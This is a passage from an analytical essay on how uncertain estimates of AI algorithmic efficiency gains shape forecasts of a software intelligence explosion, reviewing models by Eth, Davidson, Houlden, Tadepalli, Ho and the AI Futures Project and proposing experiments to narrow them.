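A is the efficiency of the best recipe, E is the compute used for experiments, and λ measures how much running more experiments helps. A positive β means that improvements get harder to find as A rises. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as E. If A grew faster than that, the increasing difficulty would slow it down, and if it grew more slowly, the extra experiments would speed it up.

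Ho and Whitfill earlier estimated λ/β for OpenAI at about 0.95. If a laboratory's compute for both training and experiments grows fourfold a year, its recipes should then improve about 3.7-fold, and effective compute should grow 15-fold. If compute growth slows to twofold a year, recipes should improve only 1.9-fold, and effective compute should grow 3.9-fold. On a logarithmic scale, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of both effective compute and time horizons.

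In that case, even a perfect split would mislead a forecaster asking what would happen if compute stopped growing. An efficiency gain of 3.5× a year would correctly describe the past but would not predict progress with fixed compute. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows around 2028. In that projection, AI systems that complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

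The model assumes that experiments, not researchers, limit progress. Its developers acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and that it rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. They also tried a version that included research staff, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving only the growth of compute cut the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so the conclusion holds if staff numbers keep growing.

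There is little evidence that growth in compute causes growth in time horizons. The similar slopes in the Llama and Qwen families support the assumption that time horizons follow a power law in compute, but Whitfill and colleagues note that rival models also predict similar slopes. Compute and time horizons have both grown steadily since 2019, but this would also happen if rising investment drove the two separately. More recent data fit the simplest causal account badly, because capabilities improved faster while, as Ho observed, frontier training runs hardly grew in the year to early 2026. Compute for experiments may have kept growing that year, but outsiders rarely see that figure.

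### What laboratories report from private data

Laboratories know how much compute they use and can, at some cost, rerun old training recipes, but they publish much less than they could learn this way. Anthropic's safety policy includes an estimate that post-training methods improve efficiency 3× a year, but Ho notes that the company called it informal and gave no reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. It also found that AI has begun to automate some components of this work while people remain involved.

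Progress could continue at the same pace even if AI were contributing a lot. Suppose capability rises 10 points in one year, 5 from compute and 5 from recipes. The next year, compute growth slows and adds only 3 points, while AI assistance raises the contribution of recipes to 7. Capability again rises 10 points, even though recipes are improving faster. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could also be doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its old pace.

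Gemini 4 Argon's score is just as hard to interpret. Mantell and Stewart noted in October that the model had brought Google closer to the frontier than at any time since February, but the score alone can't be used to tell whether compute or a better recipe was responsible. If the slope from the Llama families applies, each doubling of compute adds just under 3 points on Epoch AI's index, so more compute could easily explain a small gain but would be unlikely to explain a large one.

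*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic in November and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted some of the material.

Compute alone is unlikely to explain a doubling of that size. If the earlier pace was about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, as it was at the reasoning-model frontier, adding another 14 points a year would require compute to grow about 33 times faster each year at the Llama slope. Most of the extra progress must have come from better recipes, unless reasoning training makes compute far more valuable than it was for the Llama models. A second identification problem is whether those recipes came from AI systems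 or from more staff and experimental compute. Mowshowitz reports METR's answer only as a probability.

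## What the uncertainty does to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion

AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would set off an explosion if their growing output outweighed the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forecasters describe this balance with the returns to software research, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all research effort to date.

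Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a toy example in which progress speeds up or slows down depending on how quickly the number of papers needed to double efficiency grows. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

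The general rule follows from the definition of r. For software to double once, cumulative research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI workforce has meanwhile doubled. If twice the workforce does twice the research, the time needed is half of 2^(1/r):

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1, every doubling takes equally long. Eth and Davidson worked through one case with r below 1 and one with r above 1, both starting with a doubling that takes a month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months, so progress could be fast for a while even as it slows. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Mathematically, progress becomes infinite before the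 third month is over. In practice, r would fall as software approached physical limits, and nobody knows how far away those are.

### Counting capability as efficiency

In the toy example, software improves only by making AI researchers cheaper to run. Real improvements also make models more capable, and Eth and Davidson think these gains matter more than the savings. They count a capability improvement as one doubling of software if it raises the cognitive output of the AI systems as much as doubling their efficiency would. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI researchers, and a new recipe makes them better at choosing experiments without changing their running cost. Software has doubled if they now do the work of 20,000 of the old ones, and doubled twice if they do the work of 40,000.

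To apply this definition, the company would have to find out how many old researchers would match 10,000 new ones at work that only the new ones have done. This is the problem of F_old(P) again, with copies of a running model in place of training compute. There may be no such number. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard models of research imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford. If no number of students would, then a change that makes students as good as Radford is worth infinitely many doublings.

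Eth and Davidson therefore define an unmeasured quantity in the unit of a measured one, but they still have to guess the conversion rate. Their firmest evidence is Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which compared the fall in training compute with the growth in the number of researchers and gave r = 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates in four other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson judged that improvements after pre-training might raise r by up to a factor of 2, and capability improvements plausibly by another factor of 2, which gave a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because an explosion would have to happen without growth in hardware. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1, and a factor of 2 is enough to move r from there to either end, so the guess about capability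 is large enough to decide the forecast by itself.

### How the efficiency rate changes r

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Economists measure such rates in log points, where 1.0 means growth by a factor of e, or about 2.7. Tadepalli put the growth of research staff at leading AI companies since late 2022 at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing four of the efficiency rates from earlier sections by 0.86 gives very different forecasts:

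| Efficiency rate | Gain a year | Log points a year | r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's best guess, all training | 10× | 2.30 | 2.7 | 0.65 |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate, pre-training only | 3× | 1.10 | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Gains from LSTMs onwards at a constant 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 0.64 | 0.7 | 1.27 |
| Scale-independent gains alone | 1.09× | 0.09 | 0.1 | 376 |

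Suppose again that the first doubling takes a month. At 10× a year, all the later doublings fit into the next two months. At 3× a year, the explosion still happens but takes about seven months. At 1.9× a year, software improves 64-fold in the first year and only about fivefold in the second. In the last row, the second doubling takes 31 years.

The dividing line is an efficiency rate of 2.4× a year, equal to the growth rate of the research staff. Ho's 80% range for the efficiency rate, 2× to 50×, includes values on both sides of it. Tadepalli considered research growth from 0.64 to 1.15 log points a year, where the upper end also counts computing power for experiments. That range puts the line anywhere from 1.9× to 3.2× a year, so a rate of 3× could mean either outcome. If analysts counted all research and engineering staff in the sector, which grew only about 23% a year, 3× would give r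 = 5.3.

A forecaster needs the yearly gain at and above the frontier while compute stays fixed, and none of the four rates measures it. The 10× and 3× are too high because they come from years in which compute was growing and describe levels that models had already reached. The 0.09 log points figure is too low because it leaves out gains from post-training and from the transformer, which a laboratory with fixed compute could also have invented.

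### Five adjustments and a ceiling

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used r to forecast how much progress an explosion would bring. In their scenario, each human researcher at an AI company is replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and compute then stays constant. They started from the image recognition estimate and adjusted it five times.

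| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | Efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Multiply by 1.45 | Post-training brings further gains | 4 |
| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers could no longer pick easy gains at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
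| Subtract 0.5 | Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is a measurement. Davidson and Houlden chose the factor of 2, the exchange rate between capability and copies, as a compromise between about 1.7 from toy machine learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Both estimates are based on abilities that people or models already have.

The 9/16 adjustment is the ratio of two halving times for image recognition, 9 months from Epoch AI and 16 months from OpenAI. Davidson and Houlden attributed the difference to OpenAI measuring progress at a fixed level. But Epoch AI's 95% interval ran from 4 to 25 months, so the gap could be noise. Without this adjustment, their procedure would give about 2.1 instead of 1.2.

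Davidson and Houlden then drew r from a log-uniform distribution between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of 3 on either side of 1.2. In 58% of draws r exceeds 1, so they report a probability of about 60% that progress would speed up after the first boost. That probability follows directly from the bounds they chose.

Their doubling-time formula has an extra parameter, p, for the fact that twice as many researchers working in parallel do not produce results twice as fast:

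next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Setting p = 1 gives the simpler formula above. Their central value is 0.3, at which doubling the workforce raises the pace of progress by only 23%. Whether progress accelerates still depends on whether r is above 1, but any acceleration is much gentler. At r = 2.7, each doubling takes 88% as long as the previous one, compared with 65% when p = 1.

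Forecasters also have to estimate where an explosion would end. Davidson and Houlden assumed that r falls steadily to zero at a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. They estimated this range in two steps. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, while the first such AI might take 10^28 FLOP to train, which leaves about four orders of magnitude (they allowed two to six) before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Ideal learning might be another four to ten orders of magnitude more efficient than human learning, because a brain gets little data for its size, much of that data is irrelevant to any one job, and evolution had to work within biological limits.

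With these inputs and an initial boost of 2 to 32 times the recent pace of software progress, about 60% of simulations compress at least three years of AI progress into one year or less, and about 20% compress at least ten years. A "year of progress" here is a tenfold rise in effective compute, with half of the rise attributed to software. The simulations assume that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capability as much as it has in recent years, an assumption nobody can test above the frontier.

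The same difficulty is greater for the ceiling. Davidson and Houlden define the remaining orders of magnitude as upward gains, meaning higher capability from the same training compute. They compare these with the largest well-supported gain in Epoch AI's data, about 100-fold in three years for models at the level of GPT-2. But that is a downward gain, meaning that less compute is needed to reach a level already achieved. When a reader pointed this out, Davidson agreed that it weakened the comparison and added that they knew of no data on upward gains.

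Another reader objected that the forecast's formal presentation, with its simulation and probability distributions, could make people think the inputs rested on more evidence than they did. For example, Davidson and Houlden had estimated that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might bring a 3- to 30-fold gain. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300, or 3 million, and found nothing that ruled those out.

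Davidson conceded that this estimate was especially ungrounded and said the numbers came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess, but defended the simulation as the most transparent way to show what the guesses imply, since the model is four lines long and anyone can change the inputs. The report also warns readers not to trust its exact numbers. Davidson then reran the simulation with the upper limit of ideal learning at 16 orders of magnitude above human learning instead of 10. The chance of at least three years' progress in one year hardly changed, while the chance of at least ten years' progress in one year rose from about 15% to about 25%.

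The rerun suggests that the objection applies mainly to forecasts of extreme explosions, which need a distant ceiling. The 60% depends more on r and on the size of the first boost. Both are also partly guesses. One source for the boost estimate is a survey of five researchers whose answers ranged from 2× to 20×.

### Carrying effective compute past the frontier

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its *AI Futures Model* (2025) on METR's time horizons. The forecasters guess how long the horizon must be before an AI can replace a company's entire coding staff, then extend the trend to that length to estimate how much effective compute such an AI requires. The model calculates when that much will exist from projected training compute and from software progress, which speeds up as AI takes over more of the research.

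The requirement is therefore an estimate of the compute needed for a capability that no model has, made by extending a trend beyond today's models. It depends heavily on the trend's shape. The AI Futures Project prefers a trend in which each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Users can instead choose an exponential or slowing trend, which would give a much larger requirement from the same data.

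After full coding automation, the AI Futures Project's forecast relies not on time horizons but on research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The group considers taste a better guide to an explosion than the fixed-performance trends that Davidson and Houlden used, because it expects better judgement to contribute more to the process than AI copies that take less compute to run. Progress in taste alone sustains an explosion if, with each doubling of effective compute, taste doubles more times than the research needed for the next improvement does. This happens in 38% of simulations with forecaster Eli Lifland's settings.

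The scale for research taste is based on human researchers. For example, a "superintelligent AI researcher" is one that surpasses the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that researcher surpasses the median one. No one has ever worked at that level, so nobody has observed how much effective compute it takes to reach it. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its inputs have an empirical basis and that "the rest are intuitive guesses".

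Lifland's settings put the median date for full coding automation in late 2030, which Lifland moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and shortages of data. Lifland's final forecast gives a 30% chance that superintelligence follows within a year of full coding automation and a 60% chance within three years. The group's previous model had put full automation three to five years earlier. Most of the change came from a better account of how AI speeds up research, rather than from new evidence about AI. The data do not constrain the date much if a change to the equations can move it that far.

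### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

Tadepalli tries to avoid measuring new capabilities in copies of old models by tracking capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, separately from efficiency on those tasks. Efficiency means output per unit of computing power used to run models, not train them. The tasks complement one another, so extra work on some cannot fully make up for a shortage on others.

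Because of this, neither kind of progress can sustain an explosion alone. If efficiency improves but capability does not, the tasks that only people can do limit the pace of research. Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would make research at most about six times as productive, and on 90% of the tasks at most about 370 times. If capability improves but efficiency does not, the fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of AI researchers never grows.

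Each condition becomes a return like r, which has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is simply the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research staff. The capability return is

r_C = (k × s × g) / ((1 − σ) × 0.86)

Here g is the growth of time horizons, 1.93 log points a year, and s is the 46% of that growth that Tadepalli attributes to software. k, 1.31, describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths, and σ, 0.61, describes how well tasks substitute for one another. The result is 3.45, well above 1. The efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above 1.

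Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so an explosion happens | 49% |
| Only the capability return exceeds 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return exceeds 1 | 7% |
| Neither exceeds 1 | 7% |

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion when inputs are drawn from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The simulation better shows where the uncertainty comes from. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for learning all five other inputs together. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

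The central rate of 0.92 comes from four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models at a fixed score on a science exam (1.17 log points a year). The other half is split equally between the pre-training estimate (0.99), the image recognition estimate (0.92) and the scale-independent gains (0.09). The resulting efficiency return is only slightly above 1, so the method of averaging matters. Averaging the logarithms of the four rates with the same weights gives a rate of 0.71 and a return of 0.83. Dropping the scale-independent figure from the original average gives a rate of 1.08 and a return of 1.26. The range in the simulation stops at about 7.5× a year, below Ho's best guess of 10× for training, although the two measure different things.

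Both rates are measured directly, on fixed tasks and on time horizons, so the design avoids part of the measurement gap. The gap returns when Tadepalli extends these rates into the future, assuming that each 1% improvement in the overall level of AI technology raises efficiency by one constant percentage and shrinks the human-only share of tasks by another. The condition for an explosion depends on what happens as technology improves without limit, but the data cover only a few years. Price data also give a reason to doubt that efficiency improves equally fast on old and newly automated tasks. On the science exam, prices fell 31× a year in the top score band and 1.7× in the bottom one, which would put the efficiency return at about 4 and 0.6 respectively, before adjusting for cheaper chips.

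Tadepalli also extrapolates the distribution of task lengths, assuming that above four hours, the share of work in tasks longer than a given length falls by a fixed proportion each time that length doubles. Every doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The fit rests on 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours. At the recent pace, GPT-5's horizon of about three hours would pass that length within a year, and the formula would then describe tasks that nobody has timed. Fitting from one hour upwards instead gives k = 0.52, so each doubling automates only 30% of the remaining work. The capability return still stays at about 1.4 with the other inputs unchanged, so this extrapolation could be quite wrong without changing the result.

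A subtler problem is that the model counts better work on an automated task as efficiency. If an AI becomes a better judge of research directions than any person, the model treats this as more output per unit of compute. This applies Eth and Davidson's stipulation to one task at a time. Tadepalli finds the stipulation easier to accept at that level, and for routine tasks it is. But for research taste, the ability that the AI Futures Project expects to drive an explosion, the stipulation assumes away much of the question. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, which could be one of the biggest obstacles to an explosion.

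### Two corrections in opposite directions

Anson Ho argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion make two mistakes. They use an efficiency rate of about 3× a year, when the real rate is probably nearer 10×, and correcting this raises r. They also attribute the gains to research effort, or to a mix of effort and experiment compute, when much of the measured gain may have come from using a few scale-dependent inventions with more training compute. Training compute would stop growing in an explosion, so correcting this lowers r.

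The first correction, from 3× to 10× a year, multiplies r by 2.1, raising it from 1.3 to 2.7, if research effort grew as Tadepalli estimates. The second brings r back below 1 if more than 63% of the gain would have vanished had training compute stayed constant.

The research on LSTMs and transformers supports conflicting estimates of the share of efficiency gains available without growing compute. Two scale-dependent changes account for about 90% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If none of that had been available without growing compute, r would be about 0.3. But a laboratory limited to 10^18 FLOP could still have switched to transformers, and Forethought's later calculation puts the gain at that scale at 155× out of 21,400×, or half the total in logarithms, which gives an r of about 1.4. The original paper's figure of 20× for the same scale gives about 0.8. All three estimates of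 r come from the same small experiments, and they fall on both sides of 1.

Ho leans towards the view that the second correction outweighs the first. Ho thinks inventions that greatly improve models at constant compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, and gives a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year of automated AI research. But the argument from scale applies mainly to network designs and training rules, and gains from better data may depend less on scale. In the year to early 2026, models improved although training compute hardly grew. That year looks more like the conditions of an explosion than any earlier one, which is a reason not to put too much weight on results from 10^17 FLOP.

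### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI in 2025 is also a value of r. They used growth rates of 1.1 log points a year for efficiency, 1.3 for compute spending and 0.85 for staff, and gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research effort. In an explosion, however, only the AI workforce grows. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, r has to be divided by three, and all their estimates then fall below 1, including the central value of 1.89 that they got for language models by counting research papers.

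That cut depends on an assumption about how labour and compute combine. Tadepalli cites two estimates by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how easily one can replace the other. They found that labour substitutes for compute quite easily when they counted all research compute, but hardly at all when they counted only experiments at the scale of frontier models. Existing data cannot show which kind of compute matters, so Ho and Whitfill proposed experiments.

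One experiment would separate the effect of data from the effect of algorithms by training the same model design on older and newer data, and older and newer designs on the same data. Statistical studies of published models cannot separate the two because each developer changes both at once. If most gains came from better data, Ho and Whitfill would lower their estimate of the chance of an explosion, though they acknowledge that AI systems might also be good at producing data.

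Another experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves a model. Random assignment matters because the best-funded teams usually have the best researchers. If teams with a tenth of the compute found nearly as many improvements, dividing r by three would be too large a correction, and the higher estimates would be more credible. If they found very few, extra AI researchers on fixed hardware would spend most of their time waiting for results.

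Ho and Whitfill also suggested testing how often an improvement found in small training runs survives in large ones. Eth and Davidson think small runs might offer a way around a shortage of compute, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. But predicting how one recipe scales is easier than learning which of many new recipes scales best. According to Ho, Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good in small runs and failed in large ones. Ho has since also proposed testing individual innovations at larger scales than the LSTM experiments used, and estimating efficiency gains from post-training, for which there is almost no public data on compute.

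The experiment with random budgets comes closest to the conditions of an explosion, but it would study human teams. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, AI researchers supply 900 times as much labour with no more compute than before. A compute shortage that barely slows a human team could stop most of these AI researchers.
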